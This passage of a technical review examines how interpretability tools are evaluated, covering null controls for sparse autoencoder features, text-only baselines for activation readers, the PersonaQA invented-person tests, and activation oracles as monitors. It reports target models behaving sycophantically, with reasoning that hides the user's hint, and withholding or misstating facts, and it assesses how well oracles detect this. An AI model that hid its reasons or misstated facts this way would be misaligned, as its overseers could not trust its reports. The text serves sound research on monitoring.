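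Baselines from networks that have learned little or nothing have a longer history. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some explanations of what a network relies on stay much the same after its weights are randomized. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compared learned features with random directions and found the learned ones easier to explain. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) added two more baselines, autoencoders with random weights and explanations shuffled between features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead trained autoencoders on language models whose own weights were random. In many settings, the features scored about as well for explainability as those from trained models. Scores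 fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a word received a new random vector, which removed all information about which word the network had read. Many features from the random models fired on just one or a few tokens, so the scores could be high because the network preserved its input text, even though it had computed nothing useful from it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze part of the autoencoder at random values instead of randomizing the language model. The autoencoder's five best features predicted properties of a text only 3% to 8% worse than those of a fully trained one.

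### Testing accepted labels by removing the feature

Rejecting empty features doesn't show that the accepted labels are right. If a feature helps the model predict "London", removing it should harm predictions of "London" more than other predictions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* therefore ablated each feature by subtracting its contribution from the model's activations, and calculated

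$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\text{other}}}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in the model's prediction error where the next token is $C$, $\Delta L_{\text{other}}$ is the increase elsewhere, and $\mathrm{SE}$ is the standard error of the difference. The ablation supported a label if $S$ was above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive.

The researchers chose the 150 most enriched features in each setting, 600 in total. They compared each one with three matched controls, which were features from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly but had different labels. Matched controls are a much better baseline than a random direction. Ablating a control for a "London" feature disturbs the model about as much as ablating the feature itself, but should not specifically harm predictions of "London".

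Of the 600 features, 405 had a suitable control and enough occurrences of their token in the test data. Ablation supported the labels for 45% of these features and 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% interval for the difference was 29 to 58 percentage points. Subtracting the control rate serves a similar purpose to selectivity for probes. The labels clearly carry information about what the features do, but more than half of them failed the test.

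A label might fail the ablation test because the label is wrong or because the test is insensitive, so the researchers ran a positive control. For each token $C$, they calculated the direction in activation space that most increases the model's score for $C$, and removed that direction instead of a feature. Removing it should harm predictions of $C$ in particular.

| Model and layer | Features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
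|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The positive control failed on both layers of Pythia-410M. At layer 8, removing the chosen direction usually harmed other predictions more than predictions of $C$. The ablation test supported 42% of ordinary features at that layer but only 7% of the directions meant to pass it, so the control was probably unsuitable, and its failure does not necessarily mean that the test was insensitive. Either way, the control cannot show how many real effects the test missed in this model.

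On the two layers of Pythia-160M, the test detected 0.90 of the positive controls and supported 0.40 of the features. If it were equally sensitive to both, about 0.44 of the features (0.40/0.90) would have the expected effect, so missed effects would account for few of the unsupported features. But the positive controls were directions chosen for their effect on the token, and the test may miss more of the weaker effects that ordinary features have. The 0.90 is also a favorable estimate, because the researchers used the same score to decide which layers had a valid positive control and to measure detection on them.

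Other choices also affected the results. The researchers had fixed their analysis in advance, but they changed it after a first run in which ablation supported 0.46 of features and 0.07 of controls. Among other changes, they used three matched controls per feature instead of one and counted the controls as supported only if a majority passed. With only the first of the three, the control rate would have been 0.02 instead of 0.005. They also excluded 191 features whose tokens were too rare in the test data. Counting those as failures would lower the CAR from 0.45 to 0.31, but 118 of them shared a single token, the "send" in "Townsend", which came from one article, so they are weak evidence about the quality of the labels in general.

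The CAR also depends on which consequence the second test measures. When the researchers activated features where they were normally silent, instead of removing them where they fired, predictions of the labeled token improved for 65% of the 405 features. At least one of the two tests supported 70% of the features. The activation test had no matched controls, so activating an unrelated feature might also have produced some of these improvements.

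## Text-only baselines and invented people

Many early tests of activation readers used questions about simple facts. The target model processes a short text, such as "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", and the reader has to name the country the dish comes from. A reader could pass such a test by text inversion, which means reconstructing the text from the activations and then answering from the text. Li and colleagues therefore measured how well a model does when given only the text.

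### Answering from the text alone

They compared two readers with a text-only baseline on six tasks. One reader was trained with the LatentQA method and received the activations of every token at one layer. The other, Patchscopes, used no training and received a single activation. For the baseline, they put the input text and the question into an ordinary prompt. The target, the readers and the baseline all started as copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

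| Task | Questions | LatentQA reader | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position of an athlete | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport of an athlete | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Maker of a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
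| Average of the six tasks | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The text-only baseline tied with the trained reader and easily beat Patchscopes. With a second model, Ministral 8B, it beat both, scoring 0.68 against 0.61 for the trained reader and 0.27 for Patchscopes. A high score on these tasks is therefore not evidence of privileged information.

The tie on Llama depends on how the tasks are weighted, because the average gives 36 questions about food as much weight as 1,344 about athletes' positions. If every question counted equally, the LatentQA reader would lead by about 0.71 to 0.66. That lead comes from the two athlete tasks, where its advantage is statistically significant. On Ministral, the text-only baseline is ahead with either weighting.

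A tie also doesn't prove that the reader relies on text inversion. The baseline is a copy of the target, so it computes much the same activations when it processes the text and can use whatever they contain. Bauer and colleagues make this point about their own baseline, a model trained on the same task as their activation oracle but given the text instead of the activations. In an early run it performed about as well as the oracle, though they are not sure enough of the result to offer it as strong evidence. They argue that if such a model matched the oracle on every task, oracles would be no more useful than the text for monitoring, but could still help researchers learn what a particular activation contains or audit a different model.

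The wording of the question can also override the activations. Li and colleagues inserted wrong answers into their questions. When they stated that the currency must be the shekel, the LatentQA reader's answer agreed, although the target's text was about a New Zealand coin. When they tentatively suggested the forint, its answer corrected this to the New Zealand dollar. Harmless rewordings also affected accuracy, and one lowered it by as much as 60% on the food task.

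### Reconstructing the text first

The text-only baseline had the exact text, whereas a reader that depends on text inversion must first recover it. To test whether enough text can be recovered, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct passages from layer 15 activations. They then gave each reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama that received no activations.

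Reconstruction from all the activations was almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping words. From a single activation, the better of two models scored only 13. Its reconstructions kept the structure of a passage but changed the details. In one, a team that moved "into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" in the original text moved to the Emirates Stadium instead.

| Task | LatentQA reader | Text rebuilt from all activations | Patchscopes | Text rebuilt from one activation |
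|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Country of a food | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Maker of a product | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

With all the activations, reconstruction matched or beat the LatentQA reader on currencies, foods, products and stars, but did worse on the two athlete tasks. Reconstruction errors do not explain the gap on the athlete tasks, because reconstruction scored within 0.01 of the original text on every task.

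Li and colleagues suggest that the 20-token limit penalizes ordinary chat models, which may not reach the answer in time. They also fine-tuned a model to answer LatentQA questions from text, which should have made it more concise, but it did even worse on the athlete tasks, scoring 0.52 on positions and 0.39 on sports. The reader's advantage on those tasks remains unexplained, and it is the only result in this experiment that might reflect more than text inversion.

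With one activation, reconstruction matched or beat Patchscopes on currencies, foods and products, but did much worse on athletes and stars. This comparison favors Patchscopes, which inserts the activation into each of the 32 layers and gets credit if any output is right. When Li and colleagues limited Patchscopes to a single insertion, its accuracy was between 0.06 and 0.16. Reconstruction then did better on five tasks and about equally well on stars.

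These results show that text inversion would be enough to produce most of the readers' scores, but not that the readers work this way.

### Three versions of an invented person

To test for privileged information, Li and colleagues needed facts that the target model had learned but its input text did not reveal. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They fine-tuned target models on PersonaQA, a dataset of about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people. During the test, the target processed only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the reader had to supply that person's country and favorites.

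The dataset has three versions, and each removes more of what a reader could guess from its prior.

| | Stereotyped | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mohammad Aziz | Mohammad Aziz | Gravos Brixuna |
| Country | Pakistan | France | Veloria |
| Favorite sport | Cricket | Skiing | Zephyrball |
| Favorite board game | Scrabble | Ticket to Ride | Lexical Read |
| What the prior can still exploit | What is typical for the name, and which answers are common | Which answers are common | Almost nothing |

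In the stereotyped version, a reader can recover the name and guess the other facts from it. Shuffling the facts among the people breaks the link between name and facts, but a reader that always answers "soccer" will still sometimes be right. The fantasy version prevents this too, because a model that has not read the biographies is unlikely to output "Zephyrball".

The table gives accuracies for Llama on the first two versions.

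| Fact | Stereotyped: text only | Stereotyped: Patchscopes | Stereotyped: LatentQA | Shuffled: text only | Shuffled: Patchscopes | Shuffled: LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Music | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
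| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

On the fantasy version, both readers and the text-only baseline scored 0.00 on every fact.

The stereotyped results alone would have wrongly suggested that the LatentQA reader had read the target's knowledge. It named the country twice as often as the text-only baseline with Llama, and scored 1.00 against 0.03 with Ministral. Once the facts were shuffled, its accuracy on countries fell to 0.03 with Llama and 0.01 with Ministral. The baseline was weak because chat models often refused to answer or took more than 20 tokens. A text-only baseline is therefore a fair control only if it can answer in the form that the scoring requires.

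Li and colleagues then scored the LatentQA reader's answers about a target trained on the shuffled facts against the original, stereotyped facts. The reader's accuracy on countries rose from 0.03 to 0.94. If the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the reader would usually have answered "Pakistan". This kind of error is especially harmful to an auditor because the answer is plausible but reflects nothing the target learned from the biographies.

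Patchscopes still scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games after the shuffle, both significantly above the text-only baseline. To check whether Patchscopes scored higher because it had 32 attempts per question, Li and colleagues gave the text-only model 32 as well. It then scored 0.19 on both categories and, like Patchscopes, almost zero on foods and drinks, which have many more possible answers. Most of Patchscopes' apparent success therefore came from guessing repeatedly from a short list.

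### A reader that knows more than its target

A reader might fail on the fantasy version because it was never trained on words like "Zephyrball". Li and colleagues therefore made a larger fantasy dataset, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each fact. They trained the target on all 200 people and the reader's base model on 160 of them, then tested the readers on the other 40. The readers scored well above zero on this dataset, which could mean they had learned the vocabulary needed to decode the target's knowledge.

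The reverse test casts doubt on that explanation. Li and colleagues kept the readers that had learned the fantasy facts but replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had not learned them, so a faithful reader would score zero.

| Fact | Patchscopes, target knows | Patchscopes, target doesn't | LatentQA, target knows | LatentQA, target doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
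| Food | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

This is a placebo test in the same sense as comparing deaths before the influenza season, because the target's knowledge cannot have produced these answers. The sources of bias remain: the activations contain the person's name, the questions are the same, and the reader can reproduce what it learned or guess from the short list of answers. Any score above zero therefore measures these biases.

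The scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.50 and were, on average, slightly higher than when the target knew the facts. The target's knowledge therefore made no detectable contribution to the original scores. But the comparison isn't exact, because the first test used people the reader had not studied. Its correct answers there were probably guessed or read from the activations. In the reverse test, the reader knew the names and could recall the facts. A cleaner design would use the same people in both tests and change only the target.

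Zero is also a strict standard for a reader that must answer every question. With ten equally common answers, a blind guess would be right 10% of the time, and at least one of 32 independent guesses would almost always be right. The reader's 0.12 on countries may be little more than chance. The reader could have recalled the facts or guessed them, but in either case its correct answers did not come from the target.

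In a related experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the task. The target processed a description of a person's country and tastes that ended in "Their name is", and the reader had to supply the name. When both models had been trained on the shuffled facts, Patchscopes produced the full name 15% to 19% of the time at the layers they tested. It never did when the reader had been trained on the stereotyped facts instead. This result has the same ambiguity, because the reader could decode the description from the activation and then produce the name from its own training. The informative test would pair a reader trained on the shuffled facts with a target that wasn't.

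### Whether the activations held the facts

The readers may have scored zero on the fantasy version because the facts were absent from the activations they read, even though the target had learned them. Li and colleagues confirmed that it had by having it complete sentences about each person. It was right between 50% and 92% of the time, depending on the fact, while an untrained Llama scored zero. But a model can store a fact in its weights without representing it in every activation. "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't mention sport, and the target may not retrieve "Zephyrball" until the text does.

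A positive control would settle this by extracting the facts from the same activations with another method. Li and colleagues tried a linear probe on the larger fantasy dataset, training it on 160 people and testing it on the other 40. It averaged 0.25, about the same as the LatentQA reader and below Patchscopes. A probe has no knowledge of its own, so they consider its correct answers more likely to come from the activations. But with at most ten possible answers per fact, some of the 0.25 must be chance. The score is too low to show that a good reader would have found the facts, and the probe had few people to learn from. Bauer and colleagues report a similar limit for activation oracles, which consistently matched linear probes after training on narrow tasks but never clearly beat them.

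The scoring rule adds further uncertainty because it works against wordy models, so the text-only baseline in the first experiment may be better than its score suggests. The rule also accepts accidental matches. On the fantasy version, one Patchscopes answer with Ministral was marked correct only because the expected string appeared inside a longer word. Patchscopes' scores were also unstable. When Li and colleagues reran the first experiment with the same method but on one processor at a time, its average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, which is still below the text-only baseline.

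Li and colleagues' target models all had about 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks asked for short factual answers. The results are strong evidence against two particular readers on such tasks, but they do not show whether better training or a larger model would produce a reader that conveys privileged information.

### Activation Oracles on PersonaQA

Karvonen and colleagues examined the first possibility. The original dataset was not public, so they built their own shuffled version with 100 people and 500 texts about each. They fine-tuned three open models and Claude Haiku 3.5 on the texts, then read the activations from "My name is" followed by a name. They had trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, so the oracles had never encountered the invented facts.

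For the open models, an untrained reader answered correctly about 5% of the time and the fully trained oracle about 14%. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the trained oracle reached 35%, although the choice of training data made no clear difference. Li and colleagues' LatentQA reader scored between 0% and 10% on their shuffled version, but the two sets of results come from different people and models.

The text contains only a name, and the shuffled facts don't fit the name, so neither text inversion nor stereotypes can explain the increase from 5% to 14%. Guessing might explain part of it, because a trained oracle asked for a favorite sport will name one, while an untrained reader may produce no usable answer. Running the same oracle on the original model, which never learned the biographies, would measure how often such guesses succeed. The results are still the best evidence from PersonaQA that a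 reader can report facts that are in a model but not in its input.

The score that a perfect reader could achieve is unknown. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. But they also found that the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned models themselves. If guessing does not explain this difference, those models' activations contained information that the models did not use when answering.

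### Whether a model reads itself better than another model does

If readers depended only on recovered text and general knowledge, a reader built from a different model should do as well as one built from the target. Several studies have made this comparison. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the one behind PersonaQA, proposed the privileged access hypothesis in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. It holds that models trained to explain their own internals do so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same internals.

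In the main experiment, the researchers trained several models to describe sparse autoencoder features from Llama 3.1 8B. Each explainer received a feature's vector and had to describe the text on which the feature fires. The researchers also tested the explainers on full activations. The first column of scores measures agreement with existing labels for features that were not in the training data. The second measures how well another model could use the description to predict where the activation's direction would be strong in other texts. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

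| Explainer | Features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same as the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random initial translation | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The target's own copy did much better than Qwen on full activations, and better than a Llama model almost nine times its size. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, did just as well as the copy, so the advantage doesn't require an identical model. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage to similar activations, and the last two rows support this. Because the 70B model uses longer vectors, it needs a linear map to translate the target's activations. Training that map in advance raised its score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Part of the gap between models therefore comes from imperfect translation, and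 it is unclear how much would remain if the translation were perfect.

Another of their experiments didn't require translating vectors. Qwen3 8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and the explainers had to predict whether and how its answer would change without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, and a trained Llama 58.1%. The copy could have gained this large advantage by answering the question itself without the hint. It would tend to reach the same answer as the original model, without reporting anything about that model's internal state.

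How well one model can read another's activations also depends on how those activations are translated. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six factual tasks, though they say their training may have been inadequate. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) got much better results by first training an adapter, a small network that converts the target's activations into inputs the reader can use. On questions about short texts, Qwen3 4B read Llama 3.1 8B's activations almost as well as Llama did, scoring 0.369 against 0.379 on a measure of how close an answer's meaning is to the correct one. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 0.388.

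The paper also reports a control in which the fine-tuned reader received no activations. This reader still did much better than an untrained one on classification, but it did far worse than the full system on facts and summaries, so the reader's prior cannot explain the full system's results on those two tasks. Text inversion can, because the questions are about the content of the text and the first stage of training teaches the adapter to help reconstruct it. A different model may do well on such questions because answering them doesn't require knowing what the target concluded.

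Comparing readers is thus a weak test for privileged information. A copy of the target can translate its activations more easily and shares its knowledge, and a different model can do as well when the text alone is enough. Li and colleagues propose using inputs to which the target and the reader would give different answers. If the reader switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, its own knowledge cannot explain the switch.

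## Same words, different internal state: activation oracles on reasoning tasks

Li and colleagues changed what the target model had learned. A model's internal state can also differ when it processes the same words twice, for instance because the conversation began differently. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, used such differences to test the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released. They read activations from the middle of the 64 layers of Qwen3-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

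### Complete and incomplete puzzles

The experiment used 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and one that lacked information the model needed. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. The model's reasoning about the incomplete versions was visibly confused. The oracle was therefore tested on 54 short segments of reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", which fit either version and did not reveal whether anything was missing. It read the activations at these segments and had to report whether the model was missing information.

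| Prompt | Words at the point of reading | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete run | 57% |

The last row is a same-text control for the first. The oracle reads activations at identical words, but the model was given a complete problem in one case and a defective one in the other. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 pairs. It reported missing information for 32 of the complete prompts (59%) and 31 of the defective ones (57%), so in the remaining pair it wrongly reported missing information only for the complete prompt. If the 54 pairs were independent, an oracle that detected the difference more than about 5% of the time would probably have done so at least once. The pairs came from only 25 problems, so the results are also compatible with a somewhat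 higher detection rate.

The last two rows both involve an incomplete prompt and confused reasoning. Changing only the words where the oracle read the activations lowered the rate by 21 points, so the oracle's output depended much more on those words than on the model's situation.

The oracle failed the placebo test by reporting missing information on 59% of the complete prompts. Nothing was missing from those prompts, so the reports must have had other causes, such as the wording of the question. Compared with this 59%, the 78% rate on incomplete prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 1.3, and the ratio is about 1 when the words are the same. An auditor who had only the 78% might find it convincing.

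The oracle also had to name what was missing, which it almost never did. The post's summary reports one success in 54, while the main text reports none. The "one" may be a mix-up with the single pair whose verdict changed. The abstract of the workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, gives no count and states only that the oracle cannot identify what confuses the model.

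A better reader might not have succeeded either. The model did not choose the copied words, and it may not represent the gap in the problem at all while processing "That means we only need to". A probe that could distinguish the two sets of activations would have served as a positive control, but Jakkli and colleagues report none. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the task for their own benchmark, suspect that oracles may be unable to extract this information.

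### Editing the reasoning before "Wait"

Reasoning models often stop to check or change what they have written, typically with the word "Wait". An oracle that could explain this backtracking would be useful because the text does not always give a reason. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 instances from Qwen's reasoning about arithmetic, choosing ones where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. The oracle gave a correct and specific explanation for about 230 of them. They then removed the cases that a language model could explain from the preceding text alone, which left about 100, or 4% of the instances.

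Those 100 answers might reflect something beyond the text, but some of the thousands of answers will match by luck, especially when many of the problems are alike. Scoring each answer against the reason for a different turn would show how many matches to expect from luck.

The researchers next took cases that the oracle had answered correctly and edited the earlier reasoning to introduce a different mistake, without changing the words where the oracle read activations. In one example, the model had confirmed that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the researchers replaced that step with a check of the last digit. In both versions, the oracle read activations only at a full stop and "Wait,". Its answer changed from algebraic identities to doubt about the digits other than the last.

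Many edits failed because the model stopped backtracking or backtracked for an unrelated reason. In the 15 edits that worked, the oracle updated its answer correctly eight times, gave the same answer five times, and changed to a wrong answer twice. All eight correct updates repeated a word from just before the point where the oracle read the activations. In the multiplication example, the phrase "units digit" appeared there.

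The updates show that the oracle uses the activations. It read them at identical words in both versions, so it could not have distinguished the versions from those words alone. But attention had carried information about nearby words forward into those activations, and the oracle could have recovered the nearby words from it. A same-text control therefore rules out text inversion only for the words that are the same.

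A nearby word can also be the true reason for backtracking, so the eight updates do not prove text inversion either. A researcher could test for text inversion by editing the reasoning further back and keeping the last 50 words or so unchanged. If the oracle still updated its answer, it could not have copied a nearby word.

### Predicting answers that are not in the text

Jakkli and colleagues also gave Qwen arithmetic problems with its written reasoning switched off. They asked the oracle which number the model was about to produce. In one condition, the oracle read only the activations at the formatting tokens that open the model's turn, which contain no part of the problem's text.

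The oracle kept returning the same numbers, although the true answers in four of the examples were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. It answered "the number 10" every time it was asked whether the model was about to produce a number. When the question was worded differently, it mostly answered 12, and once 123456789. It gave a made-up answer even for 1 + 1.

Changing the problem does not change the oracle's answer, which is the pattern that a control with another item's vector would reveal. Jakkli and colleagues caution that the oracle may have a consistent bias toward certain numbers and rank the right one not far below them, though they did not test this rigorously. The hard problems are also a poor test, because Qwen may not have worked out −8369 before it starts to write, or may get it wrong. The failure on 1 + 1 is more informative, since Qwen surely has that answer available.

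The researchers also tested sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to please the user. They took prompts from Scruples, a dataset of moral dilemmas, where a hint about the user's preference reliably changed Qwen's choice. They compared ten prompts with a hint and ten without. Qwen's reasoning justified the changed answer without mentioning the user's preference.

When the oracle read the model's whole turn, it separated the two groups with an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. It reached 0.55 when it used the tokens just before the response to predict which of the two answers the model was about to give. A probe scored 0.77, but on its own training data, so some of that may be memorization.

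With one response per prompt, an AUC of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.85. The hint is also confounded with the answer, because Qwen consistently chose A without the hint and B with it. A tool that detected only the chosen letter would have separated the two groups perfectly. This may partly explain the probe's score, and it would have mattered more if the oracle had done well.

### The oracle's answers without activations

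Jakkli and colleagues measured the prior directly by running the oracle without activations. They asked it about three politically sensitive topics on which Qwen models withhold or misstate facts they have learned. An auditor would like an oracle to detect this, but these oracles started as copies of Qwen, so they encode the same facts.

The oracle detected censorship in five of nine cases with activations and in seven without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that received the transcript as text also detected it in five. Nine cases are too few to show that activations made the oracle worse, but its own knowledge was clearly enough to produce answers that an auditor would have attributed to the target model.

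The ordinary copy of Qwen is an imperfect measure of the oracle's prior. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that oracle training loosened Qwen's learned restrictions, so the oracle would discuss these topics more freely than the copy even if it knew no more about them. Running the same oracle without activations avoids this problem, and they recommend it as a standard check in the workshop version.

### Faint steering and multiple-choice questions

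The oracle did much better at detecting steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. Jakkli and colleagues steered Qwen with a vector for "pirate" at strengths from 0 to 1. At 0.15, Qwen's reply was nearly identical to its normal one. A language model reading it found no change, but the oracle described Qwen as thinking about the mysteries of the sea and feeling adventurous. At 0.5, Qwen wrote entirely in pirate talk.

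This is close to a same-text control, and the oracle passes it. The text contained nothing about pirates, so text inversion cannot explain the answer. The oracle may still not have reported on the model's state in any useful sense. The steered activations contain the pirate vector, and injecting them could make words about the sea more likely in answer to any question, as injected concepts did in Lindsey's experiments. Steering is also easier to detect than a conclusion the model reached itself, because the same vector is added repeatedly. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that training a model to have a secret or a quirk may affect its activations similarly, which would explain why oracles do well on such models.

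Their other encouraging result came from multiple-choice questions. For each backtracking point, a language model wrote four descriptions of what the target might be doing, such as deciding between two conflicting results. The oracle chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that received only the words where the oracle read the activations, such as "Wait".

With only 15 questions, the difference is about ten correct answers against seven. Even if the oracle had correctly answered every question the baseline did, plus three more, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25. The baseline also had less information than it should have, because activations at "Wait" carry information about earlier words.

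The 47% is interesting in itself, since guessing among four options would give 25%. The word "Wait" says little about the reason for backtracking, so some correct options may have been recognizable from their wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) measured this kind of leak in legal tests by showing models only the answer options. It placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say and picks position $j$ with probability $q_j$, its accuracy when the correct option is in that position is also $q_j$, so

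$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{correct option in position } j) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j = 25\%$$

An average clearly above 25% must come from the content of the options. Reordering them removes position bias, but an option's wording can still reveal that it is correct. A researcher could run the same check on an oracle, without giving it activations, before trusting its multiple-choice score.

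### How the wording of a question changes the result

Multiple-choice questions are tempting because oracles often answer open-ended questions badly. In 77 attempts on varied problems, a language model rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. An answer like "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any mathematics problem, so it provides little evidence about a particular one. More specific answers were often wrong. For example, on a problem about arranging plates, the oracle described the model as rearranging the letters of "BANANA".

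Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, measured how much an activation oracle's success depends on the wording of the question. The target model, Qwen3-8B, had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but 95% of its recommendations were to walk. As a positive control, Jo had the oracle read activations from 16 passages in which the model was stating its decision to walk. With the same activations, the oracle succeeded twice when asked an open question about what answer the model would give, and 11 times when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" A negative result from one wording is therefore weak evidence unless that wording has passed a positive control.

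A question with two options forces the oracle to choose even when the activations contain no evidence. To find its default answer, Jo asked the oracle the same question about activations from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic. It answered "drive" in 19 of 23 usable cases, so "drive" was its default and "walk" looked informative. On activations from just before the model stated its decision, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs. It often did so when the passage it read contained "drive" and not "walk", which is evidence against simple copying of words.

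But the oracle may be recovering the car-wash question from the activations and answering it itself. It began as a copy of Qwen3-8B, which nearly always recommends walking, so its own answer would be "walk". Unrelated prompts such as recipes can't rule this out, because they don't contain the car-wash question.

A better comparison keeps the question the same and varies the model's decision. The oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs where the model went on to recommend walking, and in 5 of the 6 where it recommended driving. Jo suggests that the model leans toward walking by default and sometimes overrides this late in its reasoning. An oracle that answered the question itself instead of reading the model's decision would produce the same pattern, and six driving runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

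### The habit of answering "No"

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and colleagues replied to several of the negative results. They attribute the near-chance scores on tasks such as sycophancy largely to response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the evidence. Oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" by default, which is how one had an accuracy of only 0.50 on their own sycophancy test despite an AUC of 0.83. Changing "sycophantic" to "somewhat sycophantic" in a question could move accuracy by 20 percentage points, but the AUC stayed fairly stable.

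The reply does not fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, who had also reported AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60 for sycophancy. An AUC does not depend on where a researcher draws the line between "Yes" and "No", so a shifted line alone cannot explain a low AUC. The two groups used different test items, though both drew on Scruples, and Bauer and colleagues worked mainly with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The earlier test had only 20 prompts, so chance could also explain much of the gap between their results.

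How Jakkli and colleagues calculated their AUC matters too. If they used the oracle's written answers instead of its probabilities, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Pr(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{sycophantic}) - \Pr(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{not sycophantic})}{2}$$

In that case, an oracle that always answered "No" would score exactly 0.50, no matter how strong the signal in its probabilities was, so response bias could explain the low scores after all.

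Bauer and colleagues also apply this explanation to the missing-information test, but it fits poorly there because the oracle did not default to "No". It reported missing information more than half the time in every condition. The probability of "Yes" might still have differed between the same-text pairs without changing the answer, so comparing those probabilities would be a more sensitive test than counting answers.

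They also found that an oracle's score depends on how many tokens it reads. On a backtracking task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it read only the last token. The average rose to 1.54 with 5 tokens, 1.94 with 20 and 2.10 with 50. Qwen3-8B itself, given the full text, did about as well as the oracle with 20 tokens and slightly worse than with 50.

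More tokens also give the oracle more text to recover, so the rise alone is not evidence that it reads the model's reasoning. Beating a model that had all the text is better evidence, but that model had no training in this kind of question. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that a trained text-only model performed about as well as their oracle in an early run. A score of 2.10 out of 5 is also low.

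### Swapping the order of the answers

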